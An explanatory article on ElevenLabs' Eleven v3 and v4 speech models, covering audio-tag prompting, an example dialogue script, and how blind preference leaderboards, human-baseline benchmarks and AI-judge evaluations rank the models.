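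ElevenLabs advises users of both models to keep each dialogue request to 2,000 characters, or roughly two minutes of speech. Users have to split longer dialogue and join the recordings. The company's claim that v4 understands "the context of a whole scene" is therefore safest to rely on for short scenes.

### Why a tag can fail

When a tag has no effect, the likely cause is often the voice or the stability setting. For v3, ElevenLabs advised choosing a voice closer to the desired delivery and avoiding the Robust setting. It also warned that very short texts gave inconsistent results and encouraged texts of more than 250 characters. The current guide no longer includes that warning, and a mismatched voice should be less of a problem in v4.

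Regenerating the audio may also help. ElevenLabs says, based on internal benchmarks, that this solves roughly half of quality problems. But the figure was in the documentation before v4, so it isn't evidence that the new model needs fewer attempts.

ElevenLabs says v4 occasionally confuses requests for vocal styles with requests for sound effects, because it trained the model to generate both. A tag such as [thunderous] might produce a booming voice or a storm. The company recommends describing the voice explicitly, as in [low, gravelly voice]. The 2025 guide for v3 did not include this warning, although v3 could also generate sound effects.

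Neither prompting guide gives specific advice for when the model speaks a tag instead of performing it, so users can only reword the tag or try again. Sometimes the surrounding software causes the problem. ElevenLabs recently fixed a bug that made its agents read out internal references such as [procedure index="1"]. It also fixed a bug in which a reply made up only of tags could leave a call hanging until it dropped.

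Conversely, if the original text contains square brackets, such as an editor's clarification in a quotation, the model could treat the bracketed words as a direction and leave them out. Users should probably replace such brackets before generating the audio.

A tag affects the text that follows it, sometimes for longer than the user intended. ElevenLabs doesn't define how far the effect extends, and there is no closing tag. If a character shouts one sentence and speaks the next normally, the user has to mark the change, as one of the company's examples does with [pause, then normally]. The longer v4 examples include a new direction in most paragraphs, which also makes an earlier one less likely to carry over.

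A whisper tag followed by capitals and exclamation marks gives the model conflicting cues. For both v3 and v4, ElevenLabs recommends natural punctuation, clear emotional context and tags that suit the voice.

Sometimes users need a tag to conflict with the words, as when they put [sarcastic] before a cheerful sentence. A model that relied mainly on the words would get that line wrong. This makes sarcasm a better test of whether a model follows tags than [excited] before good news, which the model might read excitedly without the tag.

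ElevenLabs' streaming service rejects any tagged text for certain older voices, including one called Rachel, according to jambonz. The speech then fails, and the call switches to another provider if the developer has set one up. Developers can check for this by testing a tagged sentence before using a voice in live calls.

### One scene marked up for both models

In this invented scene, two actors rehearse late at night. Maya wants quiet, but Leo has to play an angry French chef. Their flatmate Siobhan is asleep next door. All the tags come from ElevenLabs' examples.

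| Speaker | Text for v3 | Text for v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Maya | [whispers] Keep your voice down. Shivawn is asleep next door. | [whispering] Keep your voice down. "/ʃɪˈvɔːn/" is asleep next door. |
| Leo | [frustrated] I can't whisper it. The chef is FURIOUS. | [Low, steady voice, restrained urgency] I can't whisper it. The chef is furious. |
| Maya | [sighs] Then do it once, and after that we— | [sighs] Then do it once, and after that we— |
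| Leo | [jumping in] [strong French accent] [angry] Who put sugar in my soup? [pause, then normally] How was that? | [jumping in] [said angrily in French accent] Who put sugar in my soup? [pause, then normally] How was that? |
| Maya | [laughs] Terrifying. [clapping] What's that noise? | [Gentle laugh, then sincere] Terrifying. [clapping] What's that noise? |
| Leo | [whispers] Shivawn. She's awake. | [Quietly, with controlled fear] "/ʃɪˈvɔːn/". She's awake. |

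The tag in the first line specifies a whisper, which the words already imply. The v3 script respells Siobhan's name, while the v4 script writes it in IPA. The respelling depends on how the model interprets English spelling, so it might not work for a voice speaking Polish.

Leo's first line shows the difference between a keyword and a fuller direction. The v3 tag [frustrated] doesn't specify the volume, and the capitals put the stress on "furious". The v4 direction specifies a low voice with some urgency underneath. The v4 text has no capitals because they might push the voice towards a shout.

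Maya's second line is the same in both versions. The sigh shows reluctant agreement, and the dash marks her sentence as unfinished. Leo's next turn starts with [jumping in], so both turns cue the interruption.

In the v3 script, Leo needs separate tags for accent and anger to play the chef. The v4 script combines them in one tag, [said angrily in French accent], an example from the launch post. Then [pause, then normally] should end both the anger and the accent. Without it, Leo might ask "How was that?" while still in character.

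Maya's next line combines a vocal direction, her laugh, with a sound effect, clapping from next door. Neither script specifies where the clapping comes from, so it could seem to come from Maya herself. If its position or timing matters, the user is better off adding it afterwards in an audio editor, which ElevenLabs also recommends for precisely timed effects.

Leo's last line needs a quick return to a quiet voice. The v3 script specifies only a whisper, while the v4 script adds the fear that makes the line funny.

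The user should send all six lines in one dialogue request, with one voice for Maya and another for Leo. With its tags, the v3 script has about 350 characters, which is above the minimum length ElevenLabs recommended for the alpha. For v3, the Natural stability setting is a sensible start, and the user can try Creative if the tags have too little effect. For v4, the user can lower stability gradually.

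Leo's voice is the main risk in v3, because he has to shout and whisper within three lines. An instant clone made from both loud and quiet speech would be more likely to handle both. Users could also make two clones of the same actor and assign the loud one to the chef's turn, since each turn has its own voice setting. In v4 a single voice should be enough, if ElevenLabs' claim about unfamiliar deliveries is correct.

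A user could try the whole v4 script in v3, except for the IPA. That would be a fairer comparison than giving each model its own version, because the v4 script contains more information.

### Does v4 follow directions more accurately?

Staniszewski and Dabkowski claim that v4 follows directions "more accurately than prior models" but give no figure for this. The preference results elsewhere in their post compare v4 with competitors' models, not with v3, and don't measure how often a direction worked. Reeve's figures for v3 don't measure this either, so they can't serve as a baseline.

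Limebear, who works on ElevenLabs' growth team, writes that the model will perform a line "exactly as you planned", but the company's prompting guide says tags are "not perfect yet" and recommends testing them. The guide is probably closer to what users should expect, since it is meant to help people who are already using the model.

The claim is still plausible, because ElevenLabs has relaxed its advice about matching the voice to the tag, and a company has some incentive not to give customers instructions that won't work. But the improvement could be anywhere from slight to very large.

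A fair test would give v3 and v4 the same voices, scripts and tags. Some voices should have the requested delivery in their recordings and others should not, because ElevenLabs claims a specific gain on this point. The words should be neutral or contradict the tag. "The train leaves at nine" would work with [whispers], [angry] and [sarcastic] because it doesn't strongly suggest any of them.

The testers would also generate each line without a tag. If v4 whispers "Keep your voice down" in eight takes out of ten with the tag and in seven without it, the tag adds little. They should count every first take rather than choose the best of several, and repeat each request often enough to measure how much the results vary. They could test the models both at their default settings and at the stability setting that suits each best.

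Listeners, without knowing which model made a clip, would then score several things separately:

- whether the requested delivery is present
- whether it starts and stops in the right place
- whether the model spoke every word of the script and none of the tag
- whether the speaker still sounds like the same person

A direction that combines instructions, such as [said angrily in French accent], should get a separate delivery score for each one, because the model might get the accent right and miss the anger. A single pass-or-fail score would not show which part failed. Listeners should be asked separately which clip they prefer.

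If v3 followed 80% of tags and v4 followed 90%, a test would need about 200 independent takes from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A reviewer who tries only five lines could easily miss a real improvement or perceive one that doesn't exist.

Even a modest gain in reliability would matter in a long script. The v3 version of the rehearsal scene has ten tags. If each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all ten work in about 35% of takes (0.9¹⁰). At 95%, the figure is about 60%, and the user would need an average of 1.7 takes instead of 2.9.

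## Blind preference tests by ElevenLabs and Artificial Analysis

The main listening results for v4 come from blind preference tests. Listeners hear two versions of the same text, without knowing which model made which, and choose the one they prefer. ElevenLabs has run its own tests, and Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, uses such tests for two public rankings.

### ElevenLabs' own results

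About 75% of listeners preferred v4 to competing models in blind head-to-head tests, according to Staniszewski and Dabkowski, with results ranging from 65% to 81% depending on the rival. The chart's image file is named "Expressiveness-chart", so the test may have focused on emotional speech, where v4 should do best.

The headline results don't include a direct test against v3, which would be more useful to a customer deciding whether to switch. According to *イレブンラボ、「演じる」AI音声モデル「Eleven v4」を提供開始 低遅延版「Eleven v4 Turbo」も同時公開* (2026), a press release from ElevenLabs' Japanese branch, v4 performs several tags in a row far more consistently than v3. This claim is about how well the model follows tags, not which model listeners prefer, and it comes without a percentage.

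The 72% preference that Reeve reported for the finished v3 over its alpha doesn't show how v4 compares with v3, because that test and the v4 test have no model in common. If v3 and v4 had each been tested against the same third model on the same lines, the two scores would at least have given a rough idea of the difference between them.

It is also unclear whether the 75% is a share of listeners or a share of tests. The launch post's text refers to 75% of listeners, while the chart's description refers to the share of tests that v4 won. These figures can be quite different. If each listener took 11 tests and had a 60% chance of choosing v4 in each, v4 would win about 60% of the tests, but about 75% of listeners would choose it in most of their tests. The chart's description makes a share of tests the more likely meaning.

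### How Artificial Analysis collects votes

Artificial Analysis accepts no payment from model makers for a listing or a favourable result. According to its *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, the company generates one set of clips for each model, converts them all to the same format and adjusts them to the same loudness. Listeners get two clips of the same text in random order and must play a minimum portion of each before they vote. They cannot vote for a tie.

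The texts fall into four categories: customer service, entertainment, knowledge sharing and assistants. Some contain awkward material such as codes and long numbers.

Most of the published ratings come from a paid panel. For English, the panelists are native speakers living in the US or the UK, and they never see the models' names. Members of the public can also vote on the *Speech Arena* page, where Artificial Analysis asks them to listen to at least three seconds of each clip and shows them the names afterwards. Three seconds is about eight words at an ordinary reading speed, so a hasty voter may choose before the speaker's mood changes. As a check, Artificial Analysis compares the two groups' rankings.

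On the voting page, listeners are asked to choose their "preferred voice", but according to the leaderboard's explanation, they choose the clip that sounds more natural. A theatrical reading of a line could easily win on one of these criteria and lose on the other.

In the Provider Voice Arena, each model uses its maker's own voices. Artificial Analysis normally picks eight, two for each combination of gender and accent (US or UK). It favours voices that the maker displays prominently and excludes those that aren't neutral, such as voices with highly stylised regional accents. Makers can also request particular voices. Each clip is compared with another of the same gender and accent.

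In the Controlled Voice Arena, every model clones the same eight professionally recorded speakers, so no company gains an advantage from having more attractive voices. Most models that limit the length of the recording get an excerpt of 5 to 15 seconds. The arena also ranks models in nine other languages, including Spanish and Vietnamese, with native speakers as voters. Voters still judge by preference, so a clone could win without closely resembling the original speaker.

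### From votes to ratings

Artificial Analysis turns the votes into ratings with a Bradley-Terry model. This gives each speech model a single number and assumes that the gap between two numbers determines how often listeners choose one model over the other. If model A has a rating *d* points higher than model B, then on the Elo scale:

P(listeners prefer A) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Apart from the scale, this is the same curve as in the formula for learning from listeners' preferences during post-training. The software finds the ratings that would have made the actual votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Only the gaps between ratings matter, so Artificial Analysis fixes one model in each arena at 1,000 points. In August 2026, the fixed model in the Provider Voice Arena was Zonos-v0.1, an older open model.

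This method can compare two models even if few listeners have heard them side by side. If listeners choose A over B 60% of the time, A is about 70 points ahead. If they also choose B over C 60% of the time, A is about 141 points ahead of C, and the formula predicts that listeners will choose A over C 69% of the time.

The prediction can fail if the models have different strengths. For example, A might read numbers very well while C is unusually good at expressing anger, and a single rating can't show this difference. Artificial Analysis therefore calculates separate ratings for each category of text and for US and UK accents. It also limits how many of a model's comparisons can be against a single opponent and gives less weight to very frequent pairings.

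The formula for converting a percentage to a gap is d = 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P)). For 75%, the gap is 400 × log₁₀(3), or about 191 points. The table converts the main results in both directions. The gaps for ElevenLabs' tests are calculated from its percentages, not taken from arena ratings.

| Preference | Elo gap | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 50.3% | 2 | First over second place, Provider Voice Arena, August 2026 |
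| 56% | 40 | First over ninth place, same board |
| 58% | 56 | First place over Eleven v3, same board |
| 65% | 108 | v4's narrowest win in ElevenLabs' tests |
| 72% | 164 | Finished v3 over its alpha, ElevenLabs' test |
| 75% | 191 | v4 over competitors in general, ElevenLabs' tests |
| 81% | 252 | v4's widest win in ElevenLabs' tests |

A two-point lead is negligible. If the true preference were 50.3%, it would take more than 100,000 direct votes to distinguish it from 50% with reasonable confidence.

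### Eleven v3's record before v4

In early August 2026, v3 ranked tenth of the 92 models on Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* for provider voices, with 1,173 points. Speechify's Simba 3.2 led with 1,229 and cost a tenth as much per character. The 56-point gap means listeners would choose Simba over v3 58% of the time.

v3's rating had a 95% confidence interval of 12 points either way, based on 3,920 comparisons. Simba was newer and had only 1,632 comparisons, so its interval was wider, at 16 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the gap was somewhere between about 36 and 76 points, which corresponds to a preference of 55% to 61%. Simba was therefore very likely ahead, but not by a distance that most people would notice in a single clip.

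Older ElevenLabs models ranked lower. Multilingual v2, from 2023, had 1,097 points, and Flash v2.5 had 1,081. By the formula, listeners would choose v3 over Multilingual v2 about 61% of the time. That gap is a useful comparison for v4 because it shows how much an earlier change of generation raised ElevenLabs' score on this board.

v3 had once ranked much higher. In an earlier 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, it was third with 1,176 points, behind a leader with 1,208. By August it had lost three points and seven places. Its speech had not become noticeably less popular, but eight of the nine models above it had come out after February, when ElevenLabs released the finished v3. By June, Artificial Analysis already had models at 1,212, 1,203 and 1,200 in third to fifth place.

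ElevenLabs had a second, stronger entry in the Provider Voice Arena, v3 Conversational. Artificial Analysis' *v3 Conversational Quality Elo, Speed & Price Analysis* gives it a rating of about 1,220, also in August. That is 47 points above ordinary v3, which corresponds to listeners preferring it 57% of the time. It is also only nine points below Simba's rating, so ElevenLabs was already close to the top of the leaderboard before v4.

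v3 Conversational, a variant for live calls, may have outscored v3, the model for dramatic performance, because two of the arena's four categories are customer service and assistants, and the arena's voices are neutral. Strong emotion may not suit a line about a delayed parcel. ElevenLabs built v3 Conversational from v3 and optimised it for dialogue, so much of the 47-point gap between them may come from tuning. If so, adapting a model to the right kind of speech can raise its score by nearly as much as the gap between v3 and first place, which is a reason not to credit v4's rank to its architecture.

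### Which ranking v4 led

The "#1" in the launch post refers to the Provider Voice Arena. ElevenLabs calls the ranking the "Text to Speech Leaderboard (Provider Voices)" in a picture caption in its Japanese press release.

On the day of the launch, Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS led the Controlled Voice Arena with 1,177 points, according to *全球权威AI评测平台：阿里语音合成大模型能力得分全球第一*, an item on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). This doesn't contradict v4's first place, which it earned with ElevenLabs' own voices rather than the shared cloned voices used in this arena. Alibaba's 1,177 also can't be compared with v3's 1,173 in the other arena, because Artificial Analysis calculates the two sets of ratings separately.

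The Wallstreetcn item doesn't mention v4. If v4 was already in the Controlled Voice Arena and behind Alibaba's model, it probably owed some of its success in the provider ranking to the appeal of ElevenLabs' voices. That appeal would still matter to a customer who plans to use one of those voices, but less to one who wants to clone an actor, for whom the Controlled Voice Arena is the better guide. If v4 hadn't yet entered that arena, Alibaba's first place there is not evidence about v4's quality.

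Eleven v4's first place in the Provider Voice Arena implies a minimum rating. In early August, a model needed more than 1,229 points to lead, 56 more than v3 had. This threshold is approximate, because the top scores moved by about ten points over the summer and new models may have raised it by late September. But unless the leaderboard changed a great deal, listeners preferred v4 to v3 at least 57% or 58% of the time on these texts. This is stronger evidence that v4 sounds better than v3 than anything in ElevenLabs' own tests, because outsiders collected the votes and both models are on the same scale.

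The real margin over v3 could be much larger, since a rank doesn't show how far ahead the leader is. The same reasoning guarantees only a very small margin over v3 Conversational, because a model with 1,230 points would win only about 51% of votes against one with 1,220.

A model can also lose first place on this board quickly. Alibaba's earlier model, Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus, was in first place with 1,237 points when it was released on 20 July, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里千问发布语音合成大模型Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS，登顶Artificial Analysis榜首* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Phoenix. About two weeks later, a ten-point drop, well within the margin of error, had put it in second place with 1,227.

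Companies tend to advertise a ranking while they are ahead, and a model that is ahead has often had a little luck with its early votes. The arena gives new models extra comparisons so that their ratings settle quickly. Every vote counts equally, however old, and the early luck gradually averages out. ElevenLabs could announce v4's first place within a day of the release, when its rating still rested on early votes. The launch post still included the claim when the company last updated it, on 19 October, but that doesn't establish that v4 still ranked first.

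The first-place rank is also for v4, not v4 Turbo. ElevenLabs says the two models have the same expressive features but that Turbo gives up a little sound quality for speed. For a company that runs a support line, comparing v4 Turbo with v3 Conversational is more useful, and v4's rank doesn't show which of those two is better.

### Why ElevenLabs' margins may be larger than the arena's

On the August leaderboard, the top model would have been preferred 65% of the time over a model in about 21st place, 75% over one in about 59th, and 81% over one in about 73rd. ElevenLabs reports margins of this size against its competitors. To beat the August leader 65% of the time in the arena, v4 would have needed about 1,337 points, when only 40 points separated first place from ninth.

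v4 may have made a leap of that size. But it is more likely that ElevenLabs' tests brought out larger differences than the arena does, and several ordinary features of a listening test could have this effect without any trickery.

The choice of text probably matters most. Suppose v4 wins 75% of votes on emotional lines and 52% on routine ones, and a quarter of the lines in an arena are emotional. Its overall share is then (0.25 × 75%) + (0.75 × 52%), or about 58%. A company that tested only the emotional lines would report 75%, and both results would be correct. The 75% might be more relevant to an audiobook producer.

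How testers treat undecided listeners can have a similar effect. If 45 of 100 listeners prefer v4, 15 prefer the rival and 40 hear no difference, v4 wins 45 of 60 votes, or 75%, when testers leave out the undecided. Artificial Analysis makes everyone choose. If the undecided listeners guess, v4 gets about 20 more votes and ends up with 65%. The same opinions then give v4 an Elo lead of 108 points instead of 191.

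The average also depends on which rivals are included. The range of 65% to 81% shows that some did much better than others, and adding a weak one raises the average. Listeners asked to choose the more expressive clip may pick v4 more often than those asked to choose the more natural one, especially if they think its delivery is exaggerated. A company that tests its own model will also probably use voices with a wide emotional range, which the Provider Voice Arena tends to leave out.

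The older result for v3 may show this effect too. A 72% preference for the finished model over the alpha corresponds to 164 points. If the same gap held in the arena, the alpha would have had about 1,009 points, near 70th place and well below Multilingual v2. This is possible, since the alpha was unstable. But the test may have included many lines on which the alpha tended to go wrong, in which case a general set of texts would have produced a smaller gap.

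### What preference votes leave out

Listeners who hear two clips without knowing the instruction can't judge which model followed it. If the user asked for a bored reading, many listeners may still prefer a warm one and vote for the model that ignored the instruction.

The arena's texts may not contain any tags, because every model receives the same text and some would read a bracketed instruction aloud. Other highly rated models also accept tags. The earlier Alibaba model has [gasp] and [giggles], according to 凤凰网科技. The votes don't measure how often each model's tags work, so v4's first place doesn't show whether it follows directions better or worse than the models below it.

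Leaving out stylised voices makes the provider ranking fairer, because a cartoon character and a newsreader would be hard to compare. But ElevenLabs recommends v4 for characters in games and animation, which often need stylised voices. The ranking is therefore a better guide to how v4 will narrate an explainer video than to how it will voice a character.

Artificial Analysis also adjusts all clips to the same loudness, because people often mistake loudness for quality. The adjustment preserves contrasts within a clip, such as a sudden shout. But it raises a clip that is whispered throughout to about the level of normal speech, so a listener would have to recognise the whisper from its breathiness alone.

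Artificial Analysis generates each model's clips once and reuses them, so the votes don't measure how much the results vary from take to take. A model that reads superbly half the time and strangely the other half could do well or badly, depending on which takes went into the set. Collecting more votes gives a more precise estimate of how much people like those clips, but it doesn't help predict what the next take would sound like.

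The arenas also don't test some of the more specific claims about v4. Each clip has one speaker, so the votes don't cover dialogue in which characters react to each other. The Provider Voice Arena uses US and UK voices, while v4 supports more than 90 languages. The Controlled Voice Arena covers other languages, but it uses voices recorded by native speakers of each one, so it can't show whether, for example, a Polish speaker's cloned voice would lose its accent in Spanish. Neither arena includes recordings of real people for comparison, as Design Arena's *Audio Realism Bench* does, so a model can come first without sounding fully human. Artificial Analysis measures delay and pronunciation in separate tests.

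A fairly small change would let the same voting method measure how well each model follows directions. Listeners would see a direction, such as "exhausted, trying not to cry", and choose the clip that followed it more closely. A Bradley-Terry fit would turn those votes into a second rating, so customers could compare v3 and v4 on both preference and direction-following.

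## Comparisons with human recordings and tests of separate abilities

Listeners who prefer one model to another may still find both artificial. To measure how close a model comes to sounding human, some testers include human recordings in the comparison. Others have listeners score abilities such as emotion and accuracy separately. At least two of these tests include v4, and v4 ranked ahead of v3 in both.

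### Design Arena's Audio Realism Benchmark

In Design Arena's *Audio Realism Benchmark*, vetted native speakers hear two clips of the same American English text and pick the one that sounds more human. Design Arena also records a person reading each prompt and adds that recording to the pool, so it can measure how often listeners choose a model over a person, as well as give each model an Elo rating. A model that sounded fully human should win about half of its comparisons with human recordings.

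The 500 scored prompts are private, so developers can't tune their models to them. Design Arena based them on transcripts of conversations, interviews, explanatory talks and simulated banking calls. It changed the names and topics but kept the hesitations and false starts. Most prompts take no more than about 15 seconds to speak. Numbers are written as words, so misreading digits doesn't lower a model's score.

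Design Arena tests each model with one male and one female voice. It picks the voices that the maker's documentation describes as most conversational, so the results depend partly on how a company labels its voices. It currently excludes game characters, dramatised fiction and other speech that calls for acting, so a high score would be weak evidence of how well v4 plays a character.

In secondhand snapshots of the leaderboard, v3 ranked eleventh of 12 models in August 2026, with 949 points, and v3 Conversational ranked sixth of 29 at a later date, with 1,232. Both scores are provisional, and neither is for v4. The gap between them means little because the pool of models had changed, but v3 Conversational also placed above v3 in Artificial Analysis's ranking.

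Design Arena is a startup with $7.9 million in seed funding, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. Its main product sends a user's prompt to several AI models and has the user rank the results. It benefits from attention to its rankings but has no obvious reason to favour one speech company.

### Askable's VOICE-H

Askable Labs (2026) built VOICE-H from the archive of Askable's research interview platform. The English test has 100 quotes, each ten seconds to three minutes long, from people describing emotional experiences such as frustration or excitement. The models read the transcripts aloud and have to infer the emotion from the words. Raters compare the readings with each other and with the original recordings.

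For each pair, raters score naturalness, accuracy to the text, and how well the emotion and tone fit. They then give an overall preference on a five-step scale and explain it in writing. By October 2026 the English test had 15,217 comparisons from 725 people. Each session covers a single quote, so a rater hears the same words thirty or forty times. This repetition probably makes raters sensitive to small differences, but it differs from how people normally listen to audiobooks.

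v4 joined in October and came first in English, Spanish and French. The French result is the best evidence in any of these tests that listeners prefer v4 to v3. In September, v3 had still led the French ranking, as Askable Labs reported at the time. v4 finished 97 points above it, with a 95% interval of about 63 to 136 points when Askable resampled whole raters to allow for their individual habits. On the usual Elo scale, a 97-point gap means that listeners choose v4 about 64% of the time, and the interval runs from 59% to 69%. The conversion is approximate because Askable's ratings also take account of how strong each preference was.

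The French test has only 50 quotes, and its design calls for one vote per pair of models on each quote. That gives roughly 50 direct votes between v4 and v3, so the estimate relies heavily on how each did against the other models.

In English, the top scores are too close to show which system is best. v4 had 1,109 points, two more than Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and about four more than Sonic 3.6, from the speech company Cartesia. When Askable resampled the raters, the difference between v4 and the Google model could have been anywhere from a 32-point lead for v4 to a 24-point deficit. ElevenLabs still improved considerably on its September results, when v3 was seventh of 15 systems in English, two places below the human recordings, and eighth in Spanish.

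In October, v4 ranked first in English and the human recordings ranked ninth. The recordings had come second in the first round, with 1,045 points, as Mitchell reported in *AI voices beat humans on emotion in Askable benchmark* (2026), but fell as stronger models joined. Their lower ranking does not prove that v4 sounds more human than real speakers.

Many of the human recordings have background noise or muffled sound, and the speakers swallowed words and garbled sentences. A model that reads a clean transcript has neither problem. Raters complained about the recording quality of the human clips 180 times, and the human clip lost 138 of those comparisons. The speech errors left the human speakers with the third-lowest accuracy score of the 18 systems.

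v4 also beat the human recordings on naturalness and on emotion and tone, which noise alone is less likely to explain. But an AI moderator had conducted the interviews, and people often described upsetting events to it in a matter-of-fact voice. Some raters thought that the real speaker was reading aloud. They may have preferred v4's guess at how someone ought to sound when telling such a story.

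Askable estimates that emotion and tone carried 46% of the weight in raters' overall preference, compared with 35% for naturalness and 19% for accuracy. This gives an expressive model an advantage, but raters also object to too much emotion. In the comments on v4's 420 English losses, 34 called it dramatic or over the top and six called it flat. For Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, each count was 13. These are rough keyword counts, but they suggest that v4 is more often too emotional than too flat.

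Eleven v4 did well on timing. Its hesitations and filler words drew 35 favourable mentions and 14 unfavourable ones, compared with 101 and 98 for the human recordings.

Askable Labs' *VOICE-H* page invites voice companies to have its panel evaluate their models. The company therefore benefits if developers believe they need human listeners, but this gives it no reason to prefer v4 over Google's model.

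### Vapi's Humanness Index

Vapi sells a platform for building voice agents. It clones the same human voices onto every model for *The Humanness Index*, and visitors to its site choose which of two clips sounds more human. *Homo Sapien* (2026) explains how Vapi made the human baseline. Four actors in a quiet room recorded the same 20 customer-support lines that the models read, including the false starts and filler words. Vapi processes the human and synthetic clips in the same way, so the actors' recordings avoid the poor sound quality that put Askable's interviewees at a disadvantage.

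The human recordings have a fixed humanness score of 100. In November 2026, v3 led the models with 98. The scores are based on ratings, not on the percentage of listeners who took a voice for a person. The humans were rated 1,291 and v3 1,285, and about three rating points make one point of humanness. If these ratings use the ordinary Elo scale, listeners would choose the human over v3 about 51% of the time. On the same assumption, they would choose Turbo v2, an old ElevenLabs model with a score of 77, over the human about 40% of the time.

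Scores have changed a lot as votes have come in. In June, Vapi ranked v3 fifth, with a score of 76. By mid-October it was first with 97, according to Vapi's *ElevenLabs Eleven v3* (2026). ElevenLabs may have improved the model in those four months, but the 21-point rise probably came more from additional votes and a changing set of rivals. In November, Vapi still put v3's likely rank anywhere from first to fourth.

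v4 isn't among the ten models at the top of the November list. It would hardly rank below Turbo v2, which is tenth, so Vapi has probably not tested it. v3's 98 can't serve as an estimate. Every voice in this test is a clone, and ElevenLabs says it changed how v4 captures a speaker's identity. That might raise the score, while the theatrical streak that Askable's raters noticed could lower it on a line about a lost parcel.

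Vapi lets customers switch between speech models and has cited the frequent changes at the top of the index as a reason not to depend on a single supplier. It also competes with ElevenLabs' agent platform, so it would rather see a model other than v3 in first place.

### Real World VoiceEQ

*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllón, Baird and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 speech model configurations on 30 tasks. The researchers all work at Hume AI, which sells voice evaluations and makes its own speech models. Raters from the US, the UK and Canada scored one clip at a time, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers generated three takes of every prompt, and at least three people rated each take, so these scores reflect variation between takes, unlike Artificial Analysis's votes.

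The expressiveness tasks are closer to a test of direction-following than any preference vote. Depending on the task, the model has to express an emotion specified in an instruction, infer the emotion from the text, deliver a line sarcastically, or change mood mid-utterance. Raters see what the model was supposed to do and judge whether the rhythm, intensity and voice quality achieve it.

Ayllón and colleagues conclude that naturalness, expressiveness, stable voice identity and reliability are largely independent. Reliability here means reading difficult content correctly, such as drug names and reference numbers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash scored highest on expressiveness, at 3.64, but Fish Audio's S2 and Cartesia's Sonic 3.5 tied for first on voice identity. No model was in the top five for all seven abilities.

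The word "largely" is needed in that conclusion because the three Gemini models were all in the top five for acting, expressiveness and reliability. These abilities can therefore go together, at least among one company's models.

The researchers also found that a model can score well on identity because its voice barely changes when it is told to scream or gasp. ElevenLabs says v4 improved on both identity and expression, so testers should score the two on the same clips.

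The paper came out before v4, but Hume AI has since added it to the leaderboard. In mid-October, the overall scores in Hume AI's *Real World VoiceEQ* were:

| Model | Score | Rank among 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.92 | 1 |
| Eleven v4 Turbo | 0.91 | 3 |
| Eleven v4 | 0.90 | 4 |
| Eleven v3 Conversational | 0.77 | 10 |
| Eleven v3 | 0.71 | 15 |
| Multilingual v2 | 0.64 | 21 |
| Flash v2.5 | 0.57 | 26 |

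This is one of the few outside results for v4 Turbo, and it shows a clear gain over v3 Conversational, the model it effectively replaced. v4 Turbo's score matches v4's, although ElevenLabs says Turbo has somewhat lower sound quality. Both could be true, because the overall score does not measure sound quality separately.

Hume AI calculates that score from two axes, expressivity and reliability, with a method called TOPSIS. For each model it takes the distance to an ideal corner, where both values are as high as possible (*d*⁺), and to the opposite corner, where both are as low as possible (*d*⁻). The standard formula is:

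score = *d*⁻ / (*d*⁺ + *d*⁻)

Suppose both axes run from 0 to 1 and count equally. A model with 0.9 for expressivity and 0.5 for reliability scores about 0.67 overall, and so does a model with those values reversed. An overall score of 0.90 requires at least about 0.8 on each axis, so v4 appears to be strong on both. v3's 0.71 could reflect weak expression, weak reliability or some of each, so the totals don't show which of them v4 improved more. Hume AI's own researchers advise against judging a model by a single combined number, for much the same reason.

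The choice of voice may also have hurt v3's results. In the July paper, Ayllón and colleagues tested it with a default voice called Rachel. That is also the name of one of the older voices that can't handle tagged text in ElevenLabs' streaming service. If Hume AI used a more suitable voice for v4, part of the difference between v3 and v4 comes from the voice.

Hume AI has a commercial interest in complicated evaluations because it sells them, but it ranks its own open model, TADA, only 32nd on the list.

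### EmergentTTS-Eval and the model as judge

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so some researchers use an AI model to rate speech instead. The best-known example is *EmergentTTS-Eval* (Manku, Tang and colleagues, 2025), from Boson AI, which also makes speech models. The researchers started with a small set of human-written examples and used language models to make them progressively harder, producing 1,645 test texts in six categories: emotions, non-verbal sounds and emphasis, foreign words, complex syntax, questions, and difficult pronunciation.

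The judge is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that can process audio. It receives the text, the category and detailed scoring instructions, followed by a clip from the model under test and one from a fixed baseline, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini TTS, in random order. It then gives reasons tied to moments in the audio, scores each clip from 0 to 3, and names a winner or a tie. The result is a win rate, with each tie counting as half a win:

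win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

In the emotion category, the texts are stories with long quotations in which a feeling builds and then gives way to a contrasting one. The judge considers whether the voice follows those changes. Manku and colleagues tested only one ElevenLabs model, Multilingual v2, which lost to the baseline more often than it won. This result is two generations old, so customers can't use it to judge v3 or v4.

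Manku and colleagues found a high correlation between the judge's win rates and human preferences. But the models they tested had win rates from 9% to 65%, and a judge can rank such different models roughly correctly without detecting small differences in speech. Distinguishing v4 from Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS would be much harder.

Ayllón and colleagues compared seven audio models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with human raters. On expressive tasks, the average correlation was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. It fell to 0.25 when they removed the tasks in which the text or instructions revealed the emotion. Hume AI's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026) says that the judges sometimes seemed to infer the emotion from the text. For example, a judge may rate a fairly flat voice as sad because the text is about a grieving widow.

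The judges' accuracy also depends on the format of the test. When they had to name the emotion in a single clip from 48 options, the best was right 22.7% of the time. When they had to decide which of two clips expressed a given emotion more strongly, the best reached 88.5%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro close behind. EmergentTTS-Eval uses pairs, the format in which the judges did better, but it also gives the judge the text.

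An AI judge is useful for catching a mispronounced word or a missing laugh, and perhaps for screening many takes. Results from human listeners should take precedence over its scores for sarcasm, subtext and whether a character is believable.

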